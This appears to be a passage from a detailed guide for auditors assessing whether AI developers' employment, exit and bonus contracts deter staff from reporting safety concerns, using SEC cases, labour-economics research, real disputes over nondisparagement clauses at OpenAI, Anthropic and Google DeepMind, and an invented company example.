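D. E. Shaw improved its employment contract years before it improved its exit papers. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of D. E. Shaw & Co, L.P* (2023), by September 2019 nearly all current staff had signed a new employment agreement that exempted voluntary reports to regulators. But until June 2023 the firm kept reminding some departing staff not to disclose confidential information. The reminder quoted in the order allows only disclosures that the company has authorised in writing. It omits the new exemption and even the old contract's exception for disclosures required by law, so someone who trusted it would have thought her contract was stricter than it was.

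### Where to look for differences

- **Recruiters and managers.** A recruiter may say that nobody enforces the nondisclosure clause, or a manager may warn that critics don't get references.
- **Exit-interview scripts.** Some questions ask for information that the contract lets the employee keep to herself, such as whether she has contacted a regulator.
- **Deadlines.** The covering email may give less time than the agreement does, and OpenAI's seven-day limit in 2024 was much shorter than the period in its equity terms.
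- **Access to a lawyer.** The agreement may allow legal advice while the personnel department discourages it or refuses the extra days it would take.
- **Cover letters.** A one-page summary often includes the restriction and leaves out the exemption.
- **Replies to questions.** "It's our standard form" doesn't answer a question about what someone may report.
- **Reminders after departure.** These reach people when they no longer have colleagues to ask.

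### Rebuilding one exit file

The auditor collects every message between the company and the leaver, from the day either side gave notice until at least a year after the last day. She adds calendar entries, call records and the e-signature log, then puts everything in order by date and time. Beside each message she copies the contract term on the same subject, and she labels each difference:

- A *threat* suggests a loss that the contract doesn't impose.
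- A *promise* offers something that the contract doesn't guarantee.
- An *omission* leaves out a right that the reader needed to know about.

Finally, she finds out whether the wording came from a template or from one person.

Take an invented example. Petra, a security engineer, left Northmoor in May 2026 with $60,000 in severance pay. Her separation agreement was a new version that included these terms:

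> Employee has 21 days to consider this Agreement and may show it to a lawyer. Employee may report a possible violation of law, or a serious danger to the public, to any government agency without telling the Company.

| Date | What happened | What the agreement provides | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | Petra resigns. Her manager writes: "Leave on good terms and we'll look after you in the next tender." | Nothing about tenders | Promise, with an implied threat |
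| 7 May | Personnel sends the agreement with a letter: "Return this by 12 May so that we can pay your severance. You may not discuss our work with anyone." | Until 28 May to sign; reports to agencies allowed | Threat and omission |
| 8 May | Petra asks whether she could talk to a regulator and whether a lawyer may read the agreement. | Yes to both | None |
| 11 May | Personnel replies: "It's our standard form. Most people don't bother with a lawyer." A 15-minute call follows, without notes. | Yes to both | Omission |
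| 12 May | The exit interviewer asks: "Have you reported any concern outside the company?" Petra says no and signs that afternoon. | No duty to tell the company | Implied threat, since her severance is still pending |
| 15 June | A letter reminds her that her duty of confidentiality lasts for life. | The duty lasts, but so does the exemption | Omission |

An auditor who read only the agreement would have passed it. But the letter gave Petra three working days to sign, fewer than the five that California's section 12964.5 requires for consulting a lawyer. The deadline may have an innocent explanation, such as a payroll cut-off on 12 May, but then the letter should have said that signing later would only delay the payment.

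The deadline, the interview question and the June reminder all come from templates, so the auditor can count everyone who received them. The manager wrote the remark about the tender himself, so the auditor checks what he told others who left his team and whether Northmoor invited Petra to the next tender.

An SEC case against HomeStreet, a financial company in Seattle, shows why the exit interview and later payments belong in the file. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of HomeStreet, Inc. and Darrell van Amen* (2017), executives started looking for a whistleblower after SEC staff asked the company in April 2015 for documents about its accounting. In the exit interview of an employee who had raised the accounting problem internally, one executive said he believed he knew who had "done this" to the company.

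HomeStreet had also agreed to pay the legal costs of a former executive it suspected of being the source, within 20 days of receiving his lawyer's invoices. Before HomeStreet paid, its lawyer asked several times for confirmation that he was not. HomeStreet paid other witnesses' costs without asking them this. It told the SEC that it had wanted to understand the investigation, but the SEC found that these steps impeded contact with SEC staff. An auditor could detect this kind of treatment by comparing how long a company took to pay each former employee and what it asked for before paying.

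### Finding former employees and freeing them to talk

The file doesn't show what personnel told Petra on the phone on 11 May, so the auditor has to ask her. The auditor also needs to talk to other former employees, and she should choose them herself from the corrected list of 410 leavers. If Northmoor's managers suggested names, they would naturally think of people who left happily, and an appeal on social media would attract people with grievances.

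She invites the two people who refused to sign, everyone who asked for changes to the wording, and a random sample of the rest. The two who refused are especially useful because they can describe what the company said after they first refused.

Before she contacts anyone, she needs Northmoor's written permission. Transformer reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after the group contacted it and ran a campaign among its employees. Former staff need written permission too. The letter that lets them show their agreements to the auditor doesn't clearly let them talk about their work or criticise their managers. A fuller waiver might read:

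> Northmoor and every company in its group permit you to speak to the auditor about your work, your departure and any agreement you signed. No promise of confidentiality, nondisparagement or secrecy applies to these conversations. Northmoor will not ask who took part or what anyone said. It will not treat you differently, including over your equity, because you took part or declined.

Someone with authority to bind each company should sign it. Northmoor should also publish it on its website, because a former employee who gets an unexpected call about confidential work at her old job may suspect a trap. The company can still exclude model weights and customer data, which the auditor doesn't need.

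The waiver won't reassure everyone. AIWI has documented 16 cases in which insiders at AI and technology companies raised concerns anonymously, and six in which they were named. An auditor who insisted on using names would probably deter many of the people she most needs to hear from.

The auditor should reach interviewees through their personal contact details, keep names separate from her notes, and invite many more people than she will quote. Removing names isn't always enough to protect a source. If Northmoor knows that only two people refused to sign, quoting "a former employee who refused" narrows the source to those two. She should therefore let interviewees check any passage that might identify them. She should also tell them at the start that a court might order her to hand over her notes.

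AIWI's survey of staff at six AI companies has some useful precautions. Respondents can skip any question, including which company employs them, and AIWI advises them to use a personal device and network. To exclude impostors, AIWI asks about trivial details that only insiders would know. But the survey page promises "no metadata collection" while also explaining that AIWI monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. The monitoring may be harmless, but a cautious employee could reasonably abandon the survey after reading this, so an auditor should tell people exactly what she records.

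### Questions, bias and conflicting memories

A question such as "How did Northmoor pressure you to sign?" assumes the answer. The auditor can begin with these instead:

1. What happened between the day you gave notice and the day you signed or refused?
2. Who explained the agreement to you, and what did they say?
3. What did you think would happen if you didn't sign?
4. Did you ask for anything, such as more time, and what was the answer?
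5. After you left, whom did you think you could tell about a safety problem?
6. Did anyone explain your rights to report, or help you in other ways?

She lets people tell the whole story before showing them any documents, because a document can change what someone remembers. She asks whether they had a lawyer, but not what the lawyer advised, since that is privileged.

Suppose a reviewer invites 60 people at random and 24 agree to talk. Nine say that someone linked their equity to signing. That is 38% of those interviewed, but the share among all 60 could be anywhere from 15%, if it happened to none of the other 36, to 75%, if it happened to all of them.

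The reviewer can narrow the range by using the exit files, which she has for all 60 departing staff. Suppose she finds written messages linking equity to signing in eight of the 24 interviewees' files (33%) and ten of the other 36 (28%). These similar rates make it less likely that she heard mainly from people with a grievance. However, the files don't show what staff were told by phone.

Accounts of a call will sometimes conflict. Petra says the personnel officer told her on 11 May that refusing to sign would make her equity "complicated". The officer remembers explaining only the payroll date. The auditor must be careful how she questions the officer, because asking about that call would reveal that Petra had talked. She can ask what he usually tells departing staff about equity and then ask about several departures from the same period, or she can get Petra's consent to discuss hers.

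A message that Petra sent to a friend that evening would be better evidence than her memory months later, though it would still be her account. Similar stories from leavers who don't know each other would add much more, unless they had all read the same news reports about OpenAI. If the conflict remains, the auditor should report both versions:

A former employee told us that a personnel officer had linked her equity to signing the agreement. The officer denied it. A message from the same day supports her account, but we could not establish his exact words.

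### The comprehension test

Interviews cover people who have left. To learn what current staff think they may report, the auditor can give them three scenarios and ask whom they may tell. Suppose that Northmoor has by now adopted the model exemption, removed its ban on criticism and withdrawn the policy that sent all outside contact through the Communications team. The scenarios might be:

1. Northmoor told investors that a model had passed a safety test it failed.
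2. Northmoor lawfully released a model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon.
3. After reading only published reports, you think that Northmoor's safeguards are weak.

For each item, staff answer "yes", "no" or "not sure" for a director, the state attorney general, an outside evaluator under contract with Northmoor, and a journalist. They also write down how they know. They should work alone, without looking anything up, and the auditor should give everyone the correct answers afterwards.

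Suppose 40 safety staff take the test. In the second scenario, the contract lets them tell the attorney general, but 19 answer "no" or "not sure". Fourteen of them are on one team of 16, and the other five are among the remaining 24 staff. Eleven of the 14 mention a slide in their manager's induction talk, and the auditor finds that the slide still shows the withdrawn Communications policy. No current contract or policy contains that restriction, but it is still deterring people. The remedy is to replace the slide and correct what the manager told his team, since rewriting the contract again wouldn't help.

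An employee who wrongly thinks she may give a journalist a failed test result isn't deterred from reporting it, but she could lose her job. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) makes the similar point that gaps in a policy can lead staff to expect too much or too little protection.

Summaries can cause either error. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* asked AI companies whether they protected disclosures to outsiders such as regulators, journalists and civil-society groups. OpenAI chose "Full", the answer for protection under all the listed conditions, but added in a note that its policy specifically protected disclosures to agencies that enforce laws or regulations. An employee who saw only the answer "Full" might think it safe to call a journalist.

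Letting Northmoor's staff take questions to the legal department may not be enough, because some may be reluctant to ask. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* (AIWI, 2025) quotes an insider who was not well informed about their company's procedures and said "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". If the lawyers receive few questions, it may be because people are afraid to ask.

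The auditor should keep this test separate from general culture surveys, which ask whether people feel safe speaking up. Another insider quoted by AIWI expected a report to have "subtle, indirect consequences". That is a serious concern, but it could come from a bad manager or from seeing what happened to a colleague, and the auditor can't check it against the contract. If the auditor mixed survey answers with the test results, Northmoor couldn't tell whether to correct a slide or replace a manager.

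### When practice should outweigh the text

A documented threat should outweigh a sound contract if the departing employee could reasonably believe that the person who made it spoke for the company. One such message is enough for a finding about that employee's exit, but the auditor needs a template, a script or a pattern across several files to make a finding about the company. Northmoor can't answer Petra's complaint by pointing to the 21 days in her agreement, because its own letter told her she had five.

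Leniency needs a stricter test. Reviewers should give no credit for unwritten leniency, because the company can withdraw it whenever it likes. Even if Northmoor has ignored ten people who broke its ban on criticism, the eleventh can't be sure that it will ignore her, and the company can still enforce the clause against the critic it most wants to silence.

The Future of Life Institute's survey applied a similar standard. A company could describe its clauses as "not enforced" only if it had a written policy never to enforce them, or threaten to, against disclosures about AI safety or risk. The policy had to rule out withholding pay or equity as a means of enforcement. No company chose this option in the published answers. An auditor should ask for the same kind of written commitment whenever a company says it won't enforce a clause.

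Even a written promise of leniency can fail to fix a restrictive clause. D. E. Shaw emailed staff in 2017 about contacting regulators and then made them acknowledge policies with similar wording every year. But it kept using the old release for departing staff, and the SEC found that the firm had wilfully broken the rule. The auditor should give credit only for a promise that binds the company, reaches everyone who signed the clause and doesn't conflict with a document they sign later.

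Northmoor could fairly reply that a clause deters staff less if they know the company never enforces it. The comprehension test can show whether they know this. If nearly all of them answer correctly, the auditor should report that result alongside the finding, but she can't assume that people who left years ago would give the same answers.

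## Rating how serious a finding is

An auditor may have dozens of findings, and the developer will have to correct some before others, so the auditor should rank them by how strongly each clause is likely to deter a safety report. That depends on whether such clauses silence people, and most of the research is about other promises and about speech other than safety reports.

### What researchers have measured

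The most thorough studies concern *noncompetes*, promises not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. Some US states, including California, refuse to enforce them, but companies there use them anyway. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) used nationally representative data on 11,500 people in the US labour force. It found that people with noncompetes changed jobs less often, and that those who did move were more likely to avoid competitors, whether or not their state enforced the clauses. This doesn't prove that noncompetes were the cause, since companies may ask for them from people who would have stayed anyway.

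Ignorance of the law could explain the pattern. Prescott and Starr (2024), in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, found that employees tend to think even clearly unenforceable noncompetes are enforceable. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, about 70% of employees in states that don't enforce noncompetes believed that their state did, compared with about 75% in states that do, so beliefs had little to do with the law. The mistake probably led some employees to pass up better jobs. Telling people what the law was changed their beliefs and plans, but an unenforceable noncompete still affected their decisions about a new job.

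The best causal evidence comes from *Clause and Effect* (Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr, 2026), an experiment with a finance firm that offered a short task to about 14,000 freelance recruiters. The researchers randomly gave each recruiter a contract with no noncompete, one with a noncompete on page seven, or one with a noncompete on page one that needed its own signature. Every version also contained a nondisclosure agreement. Half the people who opened the contract with the noncompete on page seven spent 2.6 seconds or less on that page.

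About four weeks after the task, a competing firm offered the same recruiters work. At first the noncompete made no detectable difference, even for people who had signed it on page one. Then the first firm reminded everyone of their obligations. After the reminder, the page-one noncompete reduced the number working for the competitor by 36%, and the page-seven noncompete reduced it by 52%. The page-seven version deterred those who had signed it as much as a pay cut of about $50 an hour. Later, the first firm released some people early, and they were 20% more likely to apply for a job at a competitor than those it hadn't yet released.

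Studies of nondisclosure agreements come closer to the auditor's question. California, New Jersey and Illinois passed laws that stopped companies from using these agreements to hide illegal conduct at work. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, examined what employees then wrote on Glassdoor, a website where staff review their employers. The results below come from Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026):

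- The average employer's rating fell by about 6%, mostly because of companies that already had low ratings.
- Mentions of harassment rose by 24%.
- The section on an employer's faults became about 8% longer, while the section on its merits stayed the same length.
- Reviewers became less likely to hide details about who they were.

An earlier draft, *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2022), also reported a rise in work-related complaints to federal agencies. This may be the most useful result for an auditor, because those employees complained to the authorities rather than on a website.

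*Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that after states limited these agreements, there were more news articles about the affected companies, especially about legal issues and social responsibility, and the articles were more negative. An early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that workplace safety improved after states limited the agreements.

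Most research on whistleblowing leaves out contracts. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, studied announcements by the US workplace safety agency about facilities that had broken its rules. Whistleblower tips from nearby facilities in the same industry rose by about 15%, and by more if the announcement mentioned the agency's whistleblowing programme. What people know about their options therefore affects whether they report.

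Employees may also keep quiet for reasons unrelated to their contracts. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act each appeared in 40–80% of cases, and whistleblowing harmed careers in roughly half. All the whistleblowers studied eventually reported, so the cases can't show how many others stayed silent.

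### How far the results apply to AI safety reports

In the experiment, freelance recruiters who refused the competitor's offer gave up a few hours' pay. Ines could lose equity worth far more by reporting a dangerous model, which should make a clause deter her more. But danger to the public might also give her a stronger reason to speak than the recruiters had to take a job. AI safety staff can often afford lawyers, and many know about OpenAI's exit papers. The effect at an AI developer could therefore be larger or smaller than in the experiment.

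The Glassdoor results have different limits. They reveal little about dangers that break no law, because the three laws protected speech about illegal conduct. Reviews are usually anonymous, but an official who receives a failed test result will often want to know who sent it. The laws followed the #MeToo movement, which encouraged people to speak up about harassment. Ratings changed most in industries where nondisclosure agreements were common, which suggests that the laws had their own effect, but these studies are weaker evidence of cause than an experiment would be.

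As of December 2026, no known study had compared the number of safety reports made by AI staff who had signed a deterrent clause with the number made by similar staff who hadn't. AIWI has been surveying staff at the leading developers, but a survey can't show what they would have reported under a different contract. Nobody has measured the separate effects of award waivers, notice duties or threats to equity. An auditor can reasonably write that a clause is likely to deter people, but has no basis for claiming that it stops a specific share of reports, such as 30%.

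### Five factors

The method below gives each finding a score from 0 to 3 on five factors, with 0 meaning that the factor is absent.

| Factor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of the restriction | A subject that rarely involves safety | Some of what an employee might say about a danger | Nearly everything she might say |
| Cost to the employee | Up to a month's pay | Up to a year's pay | More than a year's pay |
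| Number and role of signers | Fewer than 0.5 likely witnesses | 0.5 to 2 | More than 2 |
| Recipients blocked | Journalists and the public | Also evaluators, legislators or her own lawyer | Also government agencies |
| Evidence of use | The company reminds staff of the clause | It has threatened someone | It has penalised someone |

The auditor estimates the number of likely witnesses by multiplying the number of signers by the chance that each one knows about a serious danger or will learn of one within a year. This chance is a rough guess, but it is accurate enough to distinguish people who test models from people who sell them.

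She can estimate the cost with a calculation like the one for Ines's missed tender offers. She can count the blocked recipients with the disclosure grid, including any recipient for whom the contract permits the report but attaches a penalty to it. Reminders count as evidence that a clause is being used because, in the recruiter experiment, a reminder was enough to change what people did.

The five scores add up to a total out of 15. Northmoor's auditor might call a total of 11 or above serious, 6 to 10 moderate, and anything lower minor. No research supports these boundaries or the equal weights, so she should publish the five scores along with the total and treat findings whose totals are within a point of each other as equally serious.

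The rating also doesn't determine whether a clause is lawful, so Northmoor has to correct a violation of SB 53 even if the clause scores 4.

### Three findings at Northmoor

Suppose the auditor found these invented clauses before Northmoor adopted the model exemption:

- **Bonus letter.** All ten members of the model-testing team received a $300,000 retention bonus, more than a year's salary. They must repay it if they discuss test results with anyone outside the team. Northmoor has never mentioned the clause since they signed.
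- **Commission plan.** A thousand sales staff lose a month's commission if they criticise Northmoor or its products. The plan exempts reports to government agencies. Staff receive a reminder every January.
- **Exit term.** Sixty engineers signed a separation agreement that lets Northmoor exclude them from tender offers if they act "against the Company's interests", except by reporting to a government agency. Northmoor has already excluded one of them for an interview about its safeguards.

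| Factor | Bonus letter | Commission plan | Exit term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Cost | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Signers | 3 (10 × 30% = 3) | 2 (1,000 × 0.1% = 1) | 3 (60 × 5% = 3) |
| Recipients blocked | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Evidence of use | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | **11** | **8** | **14** |

The bonus letter outranks the commission plan even though a hundred times as many people signed the plan. Someone on the testing team is much more likely than a salesperson to see a failed test, would lose far more by reporting it, and can't tell a regulator. The order of all three findings stays the same if the auditor doubles the weight of any one factor. She should run that check whenever the ranking affects what the company fixes first.

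The bonus letter is also worrying because there may be nobody else to report what the team knows, which the scores don't take into account. Suppose each person who knows about a danger has a 20% chance of reporting it, and a clause halves that to 10%. If three people know and they decide independently, the chance of at least one report falls from 49% to 27%. If 30 people know, it falls only from 99.9% to 96%. Customers will probably notice a fault that salespeople notice, but people outside the team may never learn the result of an internal test.

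### Why "unenforceable" and "never enforced" don't clear a clause

The research on noncompetes suggests that many employees wouldn't know a clause was unenforceable, so it may deter them even if the company's lawyers say that no court would uphold it. In the recruiter experiment, the effect of the noncompete didn't differ meaningfully between people whose home states enforce such clauses and people whose home states don't. The comparison is imperfect because the contract named Florida law, so a recruiter in California couldn't be sure that her own state's law would protect her. But employees of AI developers are often just as unsure of their legal position.

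"We have never enforced it" is an even weaker answer. The finance firm in the experiment had agreed with the researchers never to enforce its noncompete, and the clause still kept people from accepting work from a competitor. The SEC also doesn't require proof that a clause stopped anyone. Court records are little help in checking the claim, because few disputes reach court. *Blackmail and the Wrongful Non-Disclosure Agreement* (2025) points out that courts usually see nondisclosure agreements only when one side alleges a breach and is willing to argue about it in public, so the cases are unlikely to be typical.

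A clause that Northmoor has never used or mentioned scores 0 for evidence of use and keeps its other points. If Northmoor tells every signer in writing that the clause is void, and that statement binds the company, the auditor can lower the scores for cost and recipients. She shouldn't assume that the clause no longer deters staff, given how people in Prescott and Starr's study reacted to learning the law.

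### The case that auditors punish harmless boilerplate

Companies can cite the same experiment in their defense. Before the reminder, the noncompete had no detectable effect on who worked for the competitor, and most people had barely looked at page seven. A reviewer who judged contracts by their wording alone would therefore flag many clauses that have never influenced anyone. Her instincts about which clauses deter people may also be poor, since experts who forecast the results expected the page-one clause to deter people even before the reminder.

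Weakening these clauses can also have drawbacks. *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market* (Chen, Ma and Zhang, 2026) found that start-ups hired fewer women but promoted more after states weakened nondisclosure agreements. The paper links the drop in hiring to the companies' fear of legal risk. Those laws concerned harassment, so a safety exemption might not have either effect, but an auditor shouldn't assume that removing a restriction will do no harm.

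The objection is right about most employees most of the time, but it is much less convincing about someone who has just seen a failed safety test, because she has a good reason to look up what she signed. GAO's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report to the US Congress, notes that workers who want to alert an agency may worry about what their agreements allow. Many companies also remind people of their agreements at the wrong moment, as Northmoor did when it wrote to Petra a month after she left.

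An auditor can partly meet the objection by putting all the minor findings about standard wording in one short list, with a single recommended correction. Otherwise, readers could miss the bonus letter among 40 pages on stock phrases. She should also be careful how she tells staff about her findings. A notice that describes a forgotten restriction without saying that the company has lifted it could have the same effect as the finance firm's reminder.

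### Writing the finding

A finding needs six separate parts, followed by its rating, so that a reader who disagrees can see which part to dispute. For the bonus letter, the auditor might write:

We rated Northmoor's bonus letter a serious finding (11 out of 15). We assessed it against Labor Code section 1107.1(a), which forbids a contract that prevents covered employees from telling the Attorney General about a catastrophic danger. Paragraph 3 of the letter says, "I will repay the full bonus if I discuss test results with anyone outside the Model Testing team." A tester who reported a failed test to the Attorney General would therefore owe Northmoor $300,000. All ten members of the team received the letter, and nobody else did. Seven of them told us they thought they could not contact a regulator, though we do not know of anyone who stayed silent because of the letter. An executive's assistant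 adapted it from one the company had used for a confidential merger, and the legal department did not review it. We have high confidence in the text and the number of people affected, because we read all ten letters and matched the bonuses to payroll. We have moderate confidence in the effect, because it rests on what people told us.

The letter's effect is the easiest part of the finding to overstate. The auditor has evidence of what the letter forbids and what seven people believed, but she doesn't treat either as proof that it suppressed a report. If she had found the clause by sampling letters, she would also have to state how many she had read and how many faulty ones she could have missed.

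The auditor should name a cause the company can change. "Poor safety culture" would be hard to prove and wouldn't show Northmoor what to fix. The missing legal review explains how the clause got into the letter. The same assistant may have adapted the merger letter for other teams, so their letters are worth checking too. If the auditor can't find the cause, she should say so, because the clause might reappear in next year's bonus letters.

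She should give separate confidence levels for the wording, the population and the effect. If she gives only one overall level, Northmoor's managers could use the uncertainty about the effect to cast doubt on the wording, which nobody disputes.

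## Verifying that deterrent clauses have been undone

If the auditor reports the bonus letter, Northmoor's easiest response is to announce that it will never enforce the letter. But the ten testers would still have signed a promise to repay $300,000. Before closing the finding, the auditor has to establish what protection each tester would have if the company changed its mind, and whether the testers know about it.

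### Six remedies, from weakest to strongest

| Remedy | What it gives someone who has already signed |
|---|---|
| Public statement | An argument to use if the company sues her |
| Internal promise not to enforce | The same argument, and a stronger one if the promise names her clause and group |
| Changed template for new hires | Nothing |
| Individual written release | An end to her promise, as far as the wording goes |
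| Amendment of every existing agreement | A contract that no longer contains the clause |
| Repair of losses | The money or opportunity that the clause cost her |

A court may hold a company to a promise that someone has reasonably relied on. But Ines would have to make that argument after Northmoor had started a case against her, and a company can often withdraw such a promise for the future by giving notice. An internal promise usually counts for more than a press statement because it is more specific, though a precise public statement from the chief executive would count for more than a vague message from a manager.

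A changed template ranks above both because it gives new hires full certainty, but it does nothing for people who signed the old version. The auditor should therefore record the best remedy for each group.

For someone who has left, a well-written release is nearly as good as an amendment. An amendment matters more for current staff, who may reread their contract before reporting a concern and find the old clause still in it. Amending thousands of contracts takes time, since each may need two signatures, so a company can send releases first and amend the contracts later. If it asks staff to sign a whole new contract, the auditor should compare all of it with the old one, in case it adds another restriction.

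None of this returns what someone has already lost. On the earlier assumptions, if Northmoor had kept Ines out of three tender offers, she would still be about $478,000 worse off after it gave up the power to exclude her. Some losses are hard to repair. Whistleblowers have 90 days to claim an award after the SEC posts notice of a qualifying case, so a former employee who thought she had waived her right to one may have missed the deadline. Northmoor could pay her the amount of the award itself, but it can't reopen the claim.

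### OpenAI's memo to former staff

Three AI developers have publicly corrected nondisparagement clauses, and each chose a different remedy for people who had already signed.

| | OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic, 2024 | Google DeepMind, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy for past signers | Individual notices, with varying wording | Public promise not to enforce over safety concerns | Internal promise not to enforce after departure |
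| New agreements | Clause removed from standard exit papers | Company said it was removing the terms | Ban ends when employment ends |
| Main gap | People with mutual promises | Criticism unrelated to safety | Existing contracts unchanged |
| Published count of signers | None | None | None |

OpenAI did the most to contact people. In a memo of 23 May 2024, quoted by NBC Los Angeles, the company acknowledged that each recipient "may have been informed" that they had to sign a release with a nondisparagement clause to keep their vested units. It promised not to cancel anyone's units, whether or not they had signed, which also covered people like Daniel Kokotajlo who had refused.

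Former employees quoted two versions of OpenAI's notice in the discussion under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. In one, OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", which covers the whole document but only states an intention. In the other, OpenAI released the reader from "any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision" (non-solicitation clauses restrict approaches to a company's staff or business contacts). This leaves the rest of the agreement in force, including the promise to keep its terms secret.

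One recipient, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, wanted to acknowledge the release publicly but noticed that the secrecy promise still seemed to apply, and stayed silent until the personnel department gave permission. Someone less persistent might have said nothing, and outsiders would have assumed that the ban on criticism was still in force.

Another recipient pointed out that the original agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both parties, which left the legal status of an email unclear. A company can usually give up its own rights without the other side's signature, so the email would probably have protected this person in court. The company could have removed the doubt with almost no effort by sending a signed letter.

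OpenAI's pledge to release former employees from their nondisparagement promises excluded people whose promises were mutual. It repeated the pledge and the exception in a letter to senators on 31 July, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). The exception has some logic, because each side had given something up, but OpenAI could have released the former employee and kept its own promise, or offered to end both. People with mutual terms may also have had more to criticise, since a company is more likely to agree to such terms after a dispute.

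The senators had also asked whether OpenAI would remove other terms it could use to punish critics, such as the power to exclude them from tender offers. OpenAI answered that it would not cancel vested equity and had updated its documents accordingly, but it did not address tender offers.

The notices may also have missed faults that mattered to regulators. Grassley (2024) wrote to Sam Altman on 1 August that OpenAI's agreements might be "stifling your employees from making protected disclosures" to the government. The whistleblowers' complaint to the SEC had alleged that employees had to waive whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before disclosing information to the government. Releasing employees from nondisparagement and non-solicitation clauses would not remove either requirement.

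Orrick (2024) reports that in August, members of Congress asked Altman to address five subjects by the 22nd, including OpenAI's employee handbook and its answer to the senators. Orrick also mentions employees who acknowledged OpenAI's reforms but argued that enforcement might still be necessary.

No public record shows that anyone outside OpenAI checked how many people had signed, how many received a notice, or how many had mutual promises. Bloomberg reported that the company was releasing "a majority of past employees", which could mean anywhere from 251 to 499 people if 500 had signed. According to the Canaries list, over 500 people may have signed. At the time, only five had publicly reported a release. That count is poor evidence that OpenAI failed to contact the others, because many may have preferred not to discuss it and some may have thought they weren't allowed to. Only comparing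 a list of signers with delivery records would settle the question, and OpenAI has not published those records.

### Anthropic's public reply

In July 2024, a commentator claimed that Anthropic had also asked at least one employee to sign a nondisparagement agreement and keep it secret. An Anthropic co-founder replied online that the company had routinely included nondisparagement terms in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June because they conflicted with its mission.

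He added that Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity. If that is right, an employee who refused to sign would have given up severance pay she hadn't yet earned, which is a much weaker threat than OpenAI's. Anthropic would also have had fewer losses to compensate.

The reply allowed past signers to tell anyone that they had signed, and committed Anthropic not to enforce the agreement against anyone who raised concerns about safety at the company. The permission to disclose was valuable because it removed the trap that had caught the former OpenAI employee. The commitment on enforcement was narrower than a release, because people still had to judge whether their criticism counted as a safety concern. Someone who wanted to criticise Anthropic's lobbying, for example, couldn't be sure that it would count.

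The co-founder also expressed regret that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. A former employee who left in mid-2022 replied that the agreement had explicitly forbidden any mention of its existence. Anthropic then released that person from the entire nondisparagement promise, so it was willing to go further than its public statement, at least for someone who complained publicly. The public record doesn't show whether people who kept quiet received the same offer, which an auditor would want to know.

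Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy strengthened the position with a formal promise about future and existing clauses. But a former employee who had read neither the policy nor the online discussion would still have known only the terms of the old agreement.

### The Google DeepMind dispute

The Google DeepMind clause became public on 21 October 2026, when Andreas Kirsch posted it from his 2024 confidentiality agreement. According to IBTimes UK, the clause had no exemption for protected disclosures. Kirsch has said that he raised it formally in September without result. The day he posted it, another former employee, Sofia Liguori, told the BBC that she was in principle not allowed to criticise Google for the rest of her life. Her interview led staff in Britain to check their own contracts, and some found the same wording. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling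 the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that many staff had signed the clause as a condition of employment.

In response, a Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November, a spokesperson said Google had recently removed "the post-termination aspect of non-disparagement clauses" from its terms for new hires.

As a result, three people doing the same job can have different rights:

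- A researcher who joins under the new terms may not criticise Google while she works there, but can do so after she leaves.
- A researcher who joined in 2024 has a contract that forbids criticism for life and an executive's message that the company won't use it after she leaves.
- A researcher who left before October has the same contract but may know of the message only from the news.

NDTV reports that current staff asked Google to remove the clause from existing contracts as well. Their request is reasonable, because Google has already decided that it doesn't need the lifelong ban for new hires and won't use it against former ones. The company seems to gain little by keeping the clause in older contracts. The most likely explanation may be that Google would have to change many contracts, but it could send every signer a one-page release in the meantime.

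Section 43J covers only protected disclosures, and another British reform won't fill the gap. From January 2027, new laws will void clauses in existing agreements that silence workers over harassment or discrimination, or stop victims from reporting crime, according to Khaleej Times' *UK to restrict use of NDAs to silence victims of sexual harassment* (2026). A legislature can therefore void clauses in old contracts without waiting for each employer to act. But the laws don't cover criticism of a company's AI models, and a minister conceded that they leave out freelancers.

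As of early December 2026, Google was not publicly known to have changed the existing contracts.

### What the SEC has required

The SEC has asked for more than any of the three developers has publicly documented doing. KBR had already amended its interview form when it settled with the SEC in 2015. It still agreed to make reasonable efforts to contact US employees who had signed the old form since August 2011, and to send them the SEC's order and a statement that they didn't need permission to approach a government agency.

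The SEC's 2016 settlement with BlueLinx, a distributor of building products, applied the same approach to people who had left. BlueLinx agreed to amend its severance agreements and make reasonable efforts to contact former employees who had signed them after 12 August 2011. It had to tell them that they could give information to the SEC and accept an award.

Both companies also had to certify in writing, with supporting evidence, that they had done this. The certification is useful because a named person has to vouch for it and the SEC can ask for more proof. But the requirement to make "reasonable efforts" sets no minimum number of people to reach, and the public orders don't show how many received the message, so an auditor should require those figures.

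After Foot Locker's piecemeal correction, a company should search all its templates before it certifies anything.

### The auditor's procedure

1. **Fix the list of affected people.** It should include everyone who signed the clause in any document, including settlements and paper agreements. The auditor records the date of the list, so that the company can't later improve its completion rate by removing people it couldn't find.
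2. **Match each person to a delivered notice.** A signed postal receipt or a reply counts as confirmation. An email that didn't bounce does not.
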